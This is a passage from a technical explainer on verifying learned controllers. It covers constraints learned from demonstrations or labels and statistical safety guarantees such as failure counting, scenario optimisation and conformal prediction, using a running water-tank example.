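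Szász and colleagues offer no finished solution, but they expect that a sound verifier will need a deterministic computer with known precision and a known order of operations, and will have to follow that order in its own calculations. According to *TAO* (2025), software that forces reproducible results on graphics processors exists, but it is considerably slower and takes considerable engineering effort. These drawbacks matter less for plant controllers than for large AI models, because a network of a few hundred neurons can run on a single ordinary processor that adds its numbers in the same order every time.

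## Constraints learned from data

A dynamics model can match the plant exactly and the proof can still certify an accident, if the constraint is wrong.

Engineers learn constraints from data when nobody has written them down, or when nobody knows how to. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot that shouldn't break plates, whether it is making toast or cleaning dishes. A human helper would know this without being told, so the robot's owner may never think to specify it. Plant operators may have similar unspoken rules, such as never starting two large pumps at once.

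Other limits concern damage that depends on what happened earlier. *From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) mentions a gas mask that fails after five minutes in a gassed area. No single moment in the gas is unsafe, so a rule about single states can't express the limit. An engineer who knows the rule can add a timer to the state, and N-step verification then works as before. An engineer who doesn't know which part of the history matters has to infer it from records of what went wrong.

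### A learned limit of 93

Suppose nobody knows the tank's limit, and a program has to infer it from the plant's records. These contain many safe levels up to 89 and one overflow at 97. A classifier that puts its boundary halfway between 89 and 97 learns a limit of 93, but the tank overflows above 90.

The tank is again in the lost state, at level 81 with an inflow of 4. The controller brakes at every step, so the level stops rising at 91. This is below the learned limit of 93, so a verifier can prove that the tank will always stay safe. The proof is correct for that limit, but the tank overflows at the fourth step. A runtime filter with the same limit would also allow this trajectory. The test that compares predictions with measurements would raise no alarm, because the plant behaves exactly as the model predicts.

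If $\widehat{\mathcal{S}}$ is the set of states that the learned constraint marks as safe, the proof shows only that every trajectory stays inside $\widehat{\mathcal{S}}$. For the plant to be safe as well, we need

$$\widehat{\mathcal{S}} \subseteq \mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}} .$$

An unsafe state in $\widehat{\mathcal{S}}$ is a missed hazard, like level 91 in the example. A safe state outside $\widehat{\mathcal{S}}$ is a needless prohibition, as the levels between 87 and 90 would have been if the learned limit were 87.

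People tend to notice when a learned constraint forbids safe states, because proofs fail, the filter keeps overriding the controller, or the controller can't complete its task, such as filling a tank. A missed hazard is harder to notice because the verifier still returns "verified", as it would for a correct constraint. Missing a hazard also makes the proof easier, since the trajectories have fewer states to avoid. A team that tries several learned constraints and keeps the one for which the proof succeeds may therefore be selecting for constraints that miss hazards.

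Both errors appear in an experiment in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026). A simulated four-legged robot had to keep its position at −3.0 or higher. The learning methods were given the form of this constraint and had to find only the number. An existing method, ICSDICE, learned a limit of −3.99, so a verifier using it could certify a trajectory that enters the unsafe region between −3.99 and −3.0. The paper's own method learned −2.05 from one demonstration, which wrongly excludes safe positions between −3.0 and −2.05 but could not lead a verifier to certify a violation.

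### Demonstrations by safe operators

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers a constraint from records of experts who never broke it. If an expert passes up a reward that was within reach, the program assumes that something forbade it. In the method of Kim and colleagues, the program does the following:

1. It trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible under its current guess at the constraint.
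2. It compares this policy's behaviour with the expert's, and chooses the constraint that best separates the two.
3. It returns to the first instruction with the new constraint.

The program needs the expert's objective to infer a constraint. If the tank's operators benefit from a higher level but always stop at 90, a policy with the same objective and no constraints will fill the tank past 90, and this difference from the operators' behavior suggests a limit of 90. If the operators gain nothing above 85 and never exceed it, their records are equally consistent with a limit of 86, 90 or 93, or with no limit.

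Kim and colleagues call the problem of learning constraints from expert data "ill-posed" because two constraints that differ only in states the expert never visits fit the data equally well. Programs that learn from a single task tend to forbid everything the expert didn't do. Records of several tasks help because they cover more of the state space. For a plant with finitely many states, Kim and colleagues also give a condition under which only one constraint fits. There must be as many distinct optimal expert policies as there are state-action pairs, and each expert must be able to earn a higher reward without the constraint. A tank with 101 levels, 11 inflows and 3 actions would need 3,333 such policies.

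One paper calls exact recovery of the constraint "a red herring on realistic problems" and instead proves that, with enough training, a policy that obeys the learned constraint earns at least as much reward as the expert, and its expected cost under the true constraint is at most slightly higher than the expert's. This is useful for deploying that particular policy. However, a verifier checking a different controller needs the constraint itself, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the learned constraint is correct.

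Demonstrations also show what experts avoided, but not why. An operator who keeps the level below 80 to save electricity leaves the same records as one who fears an overflow. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) groups trajectories by the experts' apparent preferences and looks for constraints that all the groups share. This should distinguish one operator's habits from the plant's limits, but it probably can't do so for a habit that every operator learned in the same training course.

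### States where failure is inevitable

Even perfect demonstrations may not reveal the limit itself. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that an idealised version of the method recovers every state from which failure is inevitable, not just the states where it has already happened. A competent operator avoids both kinds of state, so safe demonstrations can't distinguish them. For example, no safe record contains the tank's lost state at level 81.

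This appears to help verification, because the states that remain are the tank's largest invariant set, which engineers would otherwise have to compute. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses such learned constraints to train barrier functions.

The learned constraint depends on the equipment the experts used. If engineers install a valve that can change the inflow by 2 per step, level 81 with an inflow of 4 becomes safe, because the level stops at 87, but the old constraint still forbids it. If the new valve instead responds one step late, level 77 with an inflow of 4 becomes a lost state, but the old constraint still permits it. A check of only the present state would miss this danger. An N-step proof with the new valve in its dynamics model would find it, because the next state is level 81 with an inflow of 4,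 which the old constraint forbids. Anyone who applies a learned constraint to different equipment should repeat the whole proof.

### Unsafe examples from a model

Safe demonstrations alone give little evidence about where unsafe behaviour begins. ICSDICE adds data from other policies that may have broken the constraint, but such data can be difficult or dangerous to collect on a real plant. CF-KKT, by Zhang and colleagues, instead generates unsafe examples with a learned dynamics model. It randomly perturbs the expert's actions in a short segment of a demonstration and predicts what would have followed. If the altered segment would have had a higher reward than the original, CF-KKT treats it as unsafe, on the assumption that the expert would otherwise have chosen it.

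Zhang and colleagues prove that such a variant must contain a violation if the expert is globally optimal and the predictions are exact. The proof doesn't identify the step at which the violation occurs, so training raises the average danger score of the whole stretch. Zhang and colleagues don't expect the assumptions to hold exactly. If the expert overlooked a better action, the program would learn a needless prohibition, and an error in the dynamics model could have the same effect.

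On four simulated mazes, the average overlap between the learned and true unsafe regions was 0.71, against 0.43 for ICSDICE. The overlap is the area that both maps mark as unsafe, divided by the area that either marks as unsafe. This measure doesn't distinguish missing unsafe areas from forbidding safe ones, and a verifier could safely use only a map that misses no unsafe area. A map with an overlap of 0.7 might miss 30 per cent of the unsafe area, or it might include all of it and forbid 43 per cent more area than necessary.

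When a simulated vehicle followed routes planned with CF-KKT's learned maps, it spent 4 to 9 per cent of its time steps in forbidden areas, compared with 14 to 21 per cent with ICSDICE's maps. Some of these violations were steering errors, since the vehicle clipped corners in up to 6 per cent of steps even with the true map. On five simulated robots, CF-KKT had 35 to 97 per cent fewer violations than ICSDICE but did not eliminate them. The largest reduction was from 88 steps in 1,000 to 3.

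### Labelled violations

A classifier can learn a constraint directly from past behaviour labelled as safe or harmful. *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* (Low, Kumar and Sanner, 2023) does this for harm that depends on history. Its classifier is a recurrent neural network that reads a whole trajectory step by step and assigns it to a category, such as no harm, mild or severe. Experts find it easier to choose a category than to quantify the damage. Training the controller then limits the classifier's estimate of the share of trajectories in each harmful category. This limits harm on average, not in every trajectory, and depends on the classifier being accurate.

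A label for a whole trajectory doesn't show which step caused the harm. A safety critic is a network that estimates, for each step, the probability of a later violation if the controller takes a given action and then carries on as usual. Recovery RL, the method with a separate recovery policy, relies on such an estimate. The estimate applies to a particular controller, so it may be wrong after that controller is retrained.

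The accidents most important to prevent have the fewest labelled examples. Low and colleagues trained a controller that ignored side effects, then labelled its behaviour. This is harmless in a simulator, but collecting labels this way in a real plant would cause real damage. A tank that overflows once in ten years provides only one example of an overflow in that time, and if its records contain no levels between 89 and 97, the limit could lie almost anywhere in that gap. Engineers can use test samples to bound a classifier's error rate with a stated confidence, but a low average error is weak evidence of accuracy at levels between 90 and 93 if the samples include hardly any of them.

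Simulation can supply the missing labels where the physics is well understood. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019) trained a network to classify whether a power grid's operating point is secure, using labels from simulations of each point under a list of possible faults. A verifier showed that small changes to most of the tested points would not alter the network's classification. This is evidence that the classifier is consistent, but the verification can't reveal a fault that was missing from the list.

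### Rules from text

People can often describe a limit in words even if they can't write it as a formula. The system built by Dong and colleagues learns to detect when a trajectory breaks a rule stated in words. One network summarises the trajectory as a list of numbers, and a language model does the same for a sentence such as "Don't drive car after you drink wine". Training brings the two lists close together when the trajectory breaks the rule. During operation, the system reports a violation if they are close enough. A second component estimates how much each earlier step contributed to the violation, so that the controller can learn which actions lead towards one.

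Controllers trained with this system broke the rules up to four times less often than controllers trained with the true cost, probably because the true cost was given only when a violation occurred. But a trained network still determines what counts as a violation, and its boundary for a rule may be vague even when the rule is clear to a person.

A language model can instead write explicit rules that a simple program enforces. A person can read such rules, and a verifier can use them if they refer to quantities in its model. Like rules written by experts, they can still miss unsafe cases or raise false alarms. *AutoSpec* (2026) measured both kinds of error in rules for AI agents based on language models. For agents that run code, the experts' rules missed only one of 38 unsafe cases but raised 31 false alarms. For agents that act in a simulated physical environment, they raised no false alarms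 but missed 35 of 52 unsafe cases. After AutoSpec revised the experts' rules in response to counterexamples, they missed only three of those 52 cases but raised four false alarms.

### MetaAct's replay test

In *MetaAct*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) test each new rule on old records before using it. Their agents work in text-based simulations rather than physical plants. In one science task, an agent must select the thermometer before the object it wants to measure, and the wrong order can end the task immediately. A language model reads records of failed and successful attempts and proposes a rule by filling in a form that offers six rule types. A fixed program then turns the form into a guard that blocks certain actions.

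MetaAct then replays the records and notes which actions the guard would have blocked. It accepts the rule only if the guard

- blocks at least one action in 30 per cent or more of the failed attempts;
- blocks at most 15 per cent of the actions that had an effect, counted over the successful attempts and the better failed ones;
- blocks at most 10 per cent of actions in the successful attempts alone.

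If the rule fails, the language model receives the actions the guard wrongly blocked and the wasted steps the guard missed, then tries again, for up to three rounds.

The test was good at identifying needless prohibitions. On records held back from the test, accepted rules had a harmful blocking rate of 6.5 per cent, compared with 23.1 per cent for rejected rules. For blocking that Zhao and colleagues class as catastrophic, the rates were 0.2 and 10.0 per cent. The language model needed to see successful attempts as well as failures. In an early trial where it saw only failures, its rule wrongly blocked 61.4 per cent of the successful attempts.

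With the guards in place, the share of attempts that broke a rule fell from 70 per cent to zero on the science tasks and from 40 to 1 per cent on a shopping task. Telling the agent the same rules in words had almost no effect, which is a good argument for enforcing rules in software. But Zhao and colleagues counted violations with the same guards that blocked them, so the zero shows only that the agents could not break the rules they had been given, not that they avoided hazards no rule covered.

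The replay test is also weaker at detecting hazards that a rule misses. A rule can pass even if it would have done nothing in 70 per cent of the recorded failures, and a hazard that never occurred in the records can't affect the result. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that failures not covered by the evidence remain possible.

An engineer could apply the same test to a candidate rule for the tank, such as one that forbids increasing the inflow when the level is above 85. Replaying a few years of records would show how many overflows the rule would have interrupted and how many ordinary actions it would have blocked. The replay wouldn't show what the controller would have done instead, so the engineer would still need a dynamics model to find out whether the tank stays safe under the rule.

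### One-sided guarantees

Under strong assumptions, a program can learn a constraint that provably excludes every hazard. The usual method is to mark a state as safe only if the data rule out the possibility that it is unsafe.

An early guarantee covered unsafe states rather than safe ones. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) reasoned that any trajectory that does better than an expert's on the task objective must be unsafe, since the expert would otherwise have taken it. They used such trajectories to identify states guaranteed to be unsafe. Avoiding these states doesn't restrict a controller needlessly, but the controller can still have an accident because the method may miss other unsafe states.

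Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, provide guarantees in both directions. They assume that the constraint has a known form, $g(s, \theta) \le 0$, with unknown parameters $\theta$. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of all parameter values that fit the demonstrations, the states guaranteed to be safe are

$$\mathcal{G}_s = \bigcap_{\theta \in \mathcal{F}} \{\, s : g(s, \theta) \le 0 \,\}.$$

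The true parameters fit the demonstrations, so they belong to $\mathcal{F}$, and a state that is safe for every member of $\mathcal{F}$ is safe for the true parameters too. To check a state, a solver looks for parameters that fit the demonstrations and make the state unsafe. If there are none, the state is guaranteed safe. A similar search can show that a state is guaranteed unsafe. If neither search gives a guarantee, the answer is "unsure".

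Suppose engineers know that the tank's constraint has the form $h \le \theta$ and that the highest safe level on record is 89. Then $\theta$ is at least 89, and every level up to 89 is guaranteed safe. Levels between 89 and 97 could be safe or unsafe. A verifier that treats these levels as unsafe would use a limit of 89 instead of 93, and would not certify the trajectory that ends at 91.

The guarantee depends on the following assumptions:

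- The form of the constraint is exactly right. If the limit also depends on temperature, a level of 89 may be safe in winter and not in summer.
- The dynamics are known, and so is the form of the cost that the demonstrators were trying to reduce.
- Each demonstration is safe and locally optimal, which means that no small change would have reduced its cost without breaking a constraint.

The last assumption, optimality, is the hardest to defend for human operators. Chou and colleagues say that conservativeness is difficult to guarantee when demonstrations are suboptimal, although their results tended to be conservative in practice. An engineer who doubts that the operators were optimal can assume only that they were safe. More parameter values then fit the data, so fewer states are guaranteed safe, but the proof still holds. In the tank example, the limit of 89 stays the same because it never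 relied on optimality.

A cautious method can learn very little from demonstrations. In one of Chou and colleagues' examples, a robot makes detours around a box. A wall with no thickness would explain the detours equally well, so the method can't mark any region as safe or unsafe. In another example, the method has to allow for a demonstrator who prefers long paths. That preference could explain the detours without any obstacle, so the method again learns nothing.

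### Permitting only what the data entail

Safe action-model learning applies the same caution to individual actions and needs no assumption about what the operators wanted. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, 2023) presents N-SAM, which uses records of successful plans to learn when each action is possible and what it does. N-SAM permits an action only in the convex hull of the states where that action has succeeded, that is, the smallest convex region containing those states.

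Suppose operators have safely raised the tank's inflow by 1 in two states: at level 80 with no inflow, and at level 60 with an inflow of 2. An improved version, N-SAM\*, would also permit the action at level 70 with an inflow of 1, halfway between those two states. The original algorithm would not permit the action anywhere until it had a third example that was not on the line through the first two. With $n$ variables, it needs $n + 1$ affinely independent examples.

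The proof that N-SAM permits no unsafe action assumes that each action's requirements are linear inequalities that must all hold. The region where the action is safe is then convex, so it contains the convex hull of any points inside it. If a valve may open only below level 20 or above level 80, the safe region is not convex. Records of the valve opening at levels 10 and 90 would lead N-SAM to permit opening it at level 50, which is a missed hazard. N-SAM also needs complete and accurate observations, and an action must always have the same effect in the same state.

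Even when the assumptions hold, N-SAM may forbid many safe actions. Mordoch and colleagues show that for a requirement as simple as $x \le y$, no algorithm that catches every hazard can also guarantee that it will permit nearly everything safe after a fixed number of examples. Such a guarantee is possible if the requirements are separate limits on each variable. N-SAM's computing time also grows exponentially with the number of numeric variables an action involves.

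In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) apply convexity to whole policies. They describe each demonstrated policy by its average totals of known features, such as time spent at high speed. If every cost is a weighted sum of these features, any policy whose totals are a weighted average of the demonstrated totals also keeps its expected costs within the limits. The demonstrators must be safe, but they needn't be optimal and may have different, unknown goals. The guarantee covers only expected cost. Kim and colleagues object that such a policy can only recombine demonstrated behaviour and may perform badly on a new task.

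### Using learned constraints to tighten written limits

A cautious way to use a learned constraint is to add it to the limits that engineers have already written and never let it relax them. The verifier then works with

$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{written}} \cap \widehat{\mathcal{S}} .$$

When a controller must satisfy both a written and a learned constraint, and the written upper limit on a tank is 90, a learned limit of 93 has no effect and a learned limit of 87 restricts the controller further. A proof that the controller satisfies both constraints therefore also proves that the written limit holds, however wrong the learned constraint is. This matters most when the controller was trained against the learned constraint, because training can steer it towards states that the constraint wrongly marks as safe. The method gives no protection against a hazard that both limits miss. It also requires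 a written limit, which the engineers in a regulated plant may not have chosen themselves.

Extra prohibitions can cause an accident. Suppose the tank's operators hardly ever lowered the inflow twice in a row, and a program learns to forbid it. The rule only removes actions, as MetaAct's guards do, and from most states it does no harm. But from level 77 with an inflow of 4, the controller can lower the inflow only at every other step. The level goes to 81, 84, 87, 89 and 91, and the tank overflows, although lowering the inflow at every step would have stopped the rise at 87. In a plant that must operate continuously, such as a power grid, a learned rule could likewise block the only action that keeps it running.

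The remedy is to apply the learned constraint to the learned controller but not to the backup controller. In a runtime filter, the learned constraint would add one more test for each proposed action, while the stored plans would only have to satisfy the written limits. The earlier induction proof still holds regardless of what the learned constraint prohibits. A mistaken prohibition can make the filter intervene too often, but it can't prevent the backup controller from braking.

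## Statistical guarantees for trajectories

Engineers can give two kinds of assurance about a controller, and the two can sound much alike:

- No trajectory in this set violates the constraint.
- With 95 per cent confidence, at most 1 in 1,000 trajectories drawn from this distribution violates it.

The formal guarantee applies to everything in the set, however unlikely, but does not show how often the plant will leave the set. If the proof fails, engineers don't learn whether the controller breaks the constraint in one run in ten or one in a billion.

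The statistical guarantee depends on a distribution, which specifies how often each starting state and disturbance occurs. It allows some failures without identifying the states that lead to them or the damage they would do. It also contains two separate probabilities:

$$\Pr_{\text{test}}\Big[\;\Pr_{\text{next run}}[\text{violation}] \le \varepsilon\;\Big] \ge 1 - \beta .$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 1,000 and $\beta$ is 5 per cent. The inner probability is over future trajectories, and the outer one is over the random choice of test trajectories. If the true failure rate were above 1 in 1,000, a test would give a result this good at most 5 per cent of the time. Statisticians call such a guarantee "probably approximately correct". *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) compares several ways to obtain one.

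A learned verifier's safety score is the output of a network, so a score of 0.999 does not guarantee that a plan is safe or that 999 out of 1,000 such plans are. Engineers can obtain a statistical guarantee by recording what happens to the plans that the verifier accepts. If 3,000 independent accepted plans all turn out safe, the failure rate among accepted plans is at most about 1 in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence. This guarantee would be the same if the verifier had scored every plan at 0.6, because it is calculated from the outcomes and not the scores.

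### Counting failures

If a controller fails with probability $p$ in each run, the chance of $n$ independent runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. After a clean test, the 95 per cent bound is the largest $p$ for which this chance is still at least 0.05:

$$p \;\le\; 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A bound of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 clean runs. Higher confidence is cheap, since a $\beta$ of one in a billion needs only seven times as many runs, but a failure rate ten times lower always needs ten times as many.

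If $k$ of the runs fail, the bound is the largest $\varepsilon$ that satisfies

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, \varepsilon^{j} (1-\varepsilon)^{n-j} \;\ge\; \beta .$$

Bounding the failure rate at 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 runs if one of them fails and about 6,300 if two fail. For the drone that hit an obstacle seven times in a million simulated flights, the formula gives a collision rate of at most 13 in a million.

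Statistical model checking applies such counts to sampled runs of a program or a simulated plant. *Automatic Verification of LLVM Code* (2020) lists its two uses, which are estimating how likely an event is and testing whether that probability exceeds a threshold. The method suits N-step safety because N steps are enough to judge each run, whereas no finite run can show that a plant is safe forever. The simulator needs a definite probability for every random event, so if engineers know only that the rain lies between two limits, they must assume how likely each amount is.

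The choice of formula matters when failures are rare. A popular one, the Okamoto or Hoeffding bound, puts the true rate within $\varepsilon$ of the observed rate after

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(2/\beta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

runs, which is 1.8 million for an $\varepsilon$ of 1 in 1,000. The Clopper–Pearson interval, the two-sided version of the exact count above, is never wider. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that it always lies inside the Hoeffding interval.

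These bounds also assume that the engineers fixed the controller and the number of runs in advance. If they keep adding runs until the interval looks good, the real confidence may be lower than they report. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) avoids this for the Clopper–Pearson interval by calculating the worst-case number of runs beforehand. Testing many controllers has a similar effect. If a team tests 20 versions that each fail on average once in 1,000 runs, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes 2,995 runs without a failure.

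### Scenario optimisation

Engineers often want a region that will contain future trajectories, not just a failure rate. Scenario optimisation finds one by sampling $n$ trajectories and solving for the smallest region of a chosen shape that contains them all. It may discard $k$ of them as outliers to get a tighter fit. If $m$ numbers describe the region, a new trajectory leaves it with probability at most $\varepsilon$, with confidence $1-\beta$, provided that

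$$\binom{k+m-1}{k} \sum_{i=0}^{k+m-1} \binom{n}{i}\, \varepsilon^{i} (1-\varepsilon)^{n-i} \;\le\; \beta .$$

The samples must be independent, and the optimisation problem must be convex, although versions for other problems exist.

Suppose the engineers want only an upper limit on the tank's level. Then $m$ is 1, and with no discarded runs the formula reduces to $(1-\varepsilon)^n \le \beta$, the zero-failure bound. After 2,995 runs they can say with 95 per cent confidence that at most 1 run in 1,000 will rise above the highest level they recorded. A box that limits both the level and the inflow has four sides, so $m$ is 4 and the same guarantee takes about 7,750 runs. A box for a drone with 12 state variables has 24 sides and takes about 32,600 runs. The extra runs are needed because the engineers fit the region to the same data that supports the guarantee.

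The alternative is to fit the region first, freeze it, and count how many new trajectories leave it. Dietrich and colleagues call this the holdout method. It uses the binomial bound above and works for a region of any shape, with any number of parameters.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each trajectory a score and bounds the score of the next one. For the tank, the score could be the highest level over the N steps minus the limit of 90, so that a positive score means an overflow. The engineers then do the following:

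1. They choose the score and the failure probability $\varepsilon$ before looking at the data.
2. They run $n$ independent trajectories and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. They take the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$ as the threshold $C$.
4. If $C$ is zero or less, they conclude that the next run will be safe with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.

The proof is a symmetry argument. If the next run comes from the same distribution as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking, so it exceeds $C$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The position in the third instruction cannot be greater than $n$, which requires $n \ge (1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$, or at least 999 runs for $\varepsilon = 1/1{,}000$. Because each trajectory gets a single score, the proof assumes nothing about how one step depends on another.

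Conformal prediction takes a third as many runs as the zero-failure bound because it guarantees less. As Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, the probability is an average over the calibration runs as well as the next run. If the tank's peak level varies continuously, about 37 per cent of all sets of 999 calibration runs give a threshold that more than 1 in 1,000 future runs will exceed. In 5 per cent of sets, more than 3 in 1,000 will exceed it. Engineers normally calibrate once and then operate the plant for years, so they need a guarantee for the set they have. Lindemann and colleagues describe how to get one by moving the threshold up, from the quantile $1-\varepsilon$ to

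$$1 - \varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2n}} .$$

This simple correction takes about 1.5 million runs for 1 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence, though sharper versions exist.

Dietrich and colleagues compared the methods on reachable sets for a chaotic oscillator, with $\beta$ at one in a billion. With 1,500 fresh samples, the holdout method bounded the probability of leaving the set at 2.3 per cent and conformal prediction at 2.8 per cent. With 15,000 samples, the bounds were 0.7 and 0.8 per cent. Conformal prediction gave looser bounds because the researchers used the number of observed violations to choose the error rate. A valid guarantee must then account for every number they might have observed, a correction they point out an earlier paper omitted. They recommend the holdout method for a tight bound with few assumptions.

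Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) used conformal prediction in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*. Their neural controller steers a simulated car along a planned route between obstacles. They judged formal reachability tools impractical for the number of steps involved, so they simulated 1,000 runs from near each of three starting points. Every run stayed inside a sequence of safe boxes and reached the target, with disturbances up to three times as large as the original problem specified.

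Xu and colleagues conclude that a future run is safe "at 99.9% confidence", which is the average kind of guarantee. By the zero-failure bound, 1,000 runs without a failure show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is at most 3 in 1,000. Lowering that bound to 1 in 1,000 would have required 1,995 more runs, which would have taken about a minute per starting point because each simulation took less than 0.03 seconds. More seriously, the simulator drew the disturbance at each step independently. Independent disturbances partly cancel, whereas a sloping road pushes a car the same way for many steps. A formal proof over the same range of disturbances would have had to cover the slope.

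### Coverage in a given state

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 can mean a small risk in every run or certain failure in a few. Suppose the tank starts above level 86 in one run out of 1,000 and always overflows when it does. The statistical guarantee is then correct, but it doesn't help an operator whose gauge reads 87. A formal guarantee holds for every state in its starting set, so it would either cover level 87 or explicitly exclude it.

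A statistical method would ideally guarantee the same coverage in every state, but *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that this is impossible without assumptions about the distribution. According to a theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), if the starting state varies continuously, a method that guarantees 99.9 per cent coverage in each state, for any distribution, must include each conceivable outcome in its prediction with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent. For the tank, those outcomes include a level of 1,000 per cent. This is because the engineers will almost never have sampled exactly the same state before, and without assuming some smoothness, they can learn nothing about it from nearby states.

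A practical compromise is to divide the states into a few groups and test each group separately. With ten ranges of starting level, each range needs its own 2,995 clean runs for a bound of 1 in 1,000. The engineers have to start runs in the rare ranges deliberately, because waiting for the tank to reach them would take too long. The guarantee for each range is still an average over the starting levels in it.

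The distance of a missed trajectory from the rest is also unknown. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, show how expensive it is to locate the whole reachable set by sampling. Let $d$ be the number of state variables, $R$ the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set, and $g$ the most by which the dynamics can stretch a distance over the horizon. For some plants, any method that uses fewer than

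$$n = \frac{1}{2^{d+1}} \left( \frac{gR}{r} \right)^{d} \ln \frac{1}{2\beta}$$

independent samples will misplace part of the set by more than $r$ with a probability above $\beta$. Suppose $g$ is 3, $r$ is a tenth of $R$ and $\beta$ is 5 per cent. The formula gives about 260 samples for two state variables and 150 trillion for twelve. The factor $g$ itself can grow exponentially with the horizon. In experiments on a robot arm, choosing the samples cleverly reduced the number needed but didn't change how it grew with the number of variables.

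The zero-failure bound, by contrast, does not depend on the number of variables or the horizon, because it bounds only how often trajectories fail, not which states they reach.

### When operation differs from the test

All these methods assume that test trajectories and operating trajectories come from the same distribution. If the engineers test the tank in a dry summer, the guarantee from their 2,995 clean runs does not cover operation in the autumn rain. Lindemann and colleagues give simulation as a common source of mismatch, since even a photorealistic simulator differs from reality.

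A small difference between test and operating conditions can greatly weaken a guarantee, even one based on many test runs. Suppose the difference changes the probability of any event by at most 0.01. An upper bound of 0.001 on the failure rate in testing then becomes an upper bound of 0.011 in operation, and more test runs can't reduce the added 0.01.

Lindemann and colleagues describe three ways to handle such a shift:

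- Robust conformal prediction raises the threshold to allow for any operating distribution within a stated distance of the test distribution. If the distance is large, the threshold can become infinite. Someone also has to justify the stated distance.
- Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a change in how often each starting state or other input occurs. It requires the ratio of the new frequency to the old one, and the outcome of a given input must follow the same distribution as before.
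- Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the threshold during operation, raising it after each wrong prediction. It needs no assumption about the distribution, but it guarantees only the average error rate in the long run. This may be acceptable for a forecast that engineers can correct the next day, but less so if each wrong prediction is an overflow.

Retraining the controller or adding a filter changes the distribution of trajectories, so engineers need a new sample. A controller optimised against a learned verifier may even steer towards states where that verifier is wrong.

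### From steps to years

A failure rate that is acceptable for one step can be too high for a year of operation because risk compounds over steps, as it did in VELM's bound. If each step has an independent failure probability of 0.001, the chance of at least one failure in 50 steps is 4.9 per cent.

Now suppose that the guarantee covers whole windows of 50 steps, with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per window. If the controller acts every five minutes, a window lasts 250 minutes and a year contains about 2,102 windows. If the windows are independent, the chance of a failure within the year is

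$$1 - 0.9999^{2102} \approx 19\%.$$

Failures in a real plant tend to cluster, because a storm or a worn pump affects many windows in a row. The risk over a year then depends on the pattern, even though the risk per window stays at 1 in 10,000:

| Pattern of failures | Chance of any failure in a year |
|---|---|
| Either every window fails or none does | 0.01% |
| Failures come in separate batches of ten windows | 2% |
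| Windows fail independently | 19% |
| No year contains more than one failed window | 21% |

The last figure is the sum of the risks of all the windows. It is an upper limit for any pattern of failures, so engineers can safely use it without knowing how failures depend on each other. When failures cluster, fewer years have one, but those years have more failures on average. Clustering also makes backup equipment less effective. If two tanks each fail with probability 1 in 10,000 and either one can do the job, the chance of losing both is 1 in 100 million if they fail independently, but 1 in 10,000 if every failure comes from a storm that overwhelms both.

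Correlation also weakens the test. Suppose the 3,000 clean windows come from 60 separate weeks, 50 from each, and the weather is the same throughout a week. In the worst case, the engineers have only 60 independent observations, and the bound rises from 0.1 to 5 per cent.

Adding up windows also requires the tests to start from the states in which windows actually begin, and every window after the first begins where the previous one ended. If the tests all start near level 70 but the controller usually leaves the tank near 88, the guarantee covers the first window and perhaps none of the others.

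Low failure rates take a long time to demonstrate on a real plant. A bound of 1 in 10,000 per window requires about 30,000 windows without a failure, or 14 years of operation. Showing by the same method that the yearly risk is at most 1 per cent would take 300 years, and safety standards for infrastructure can require much lower rates. A simulator can run those years quickly, but its result applies only to the simulated plant.

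### "No violation found"

A verifier may return "no violation" because the controller is safe or because the verifier's model omits the dangerous trajectories. Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, tested how often their model omitted such trajectories. They grouped the states in recorded trajectories into clusters, estimated the probability of moving from one cluster to another, and used a program called Storm to check whether the probability of reaching an unsafe cluster was acceptable. Storm's result is exact, but only for this graph of clusters. They then searched for failures that the graph had missed by running simulations from risky or unfamiliar states.

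On two navigation tasks and a simulated insulin-dosing task, Storm found between 5 and 11 violations per task. With a budget of 100 runs, the search found 94 on one navigation task and 86 on the other. The researchers then added a shield that switches to a safer policy when the estimated risk is high. With the shield, Storm found no violations on either navigation task, but the search still found 63 and 57.

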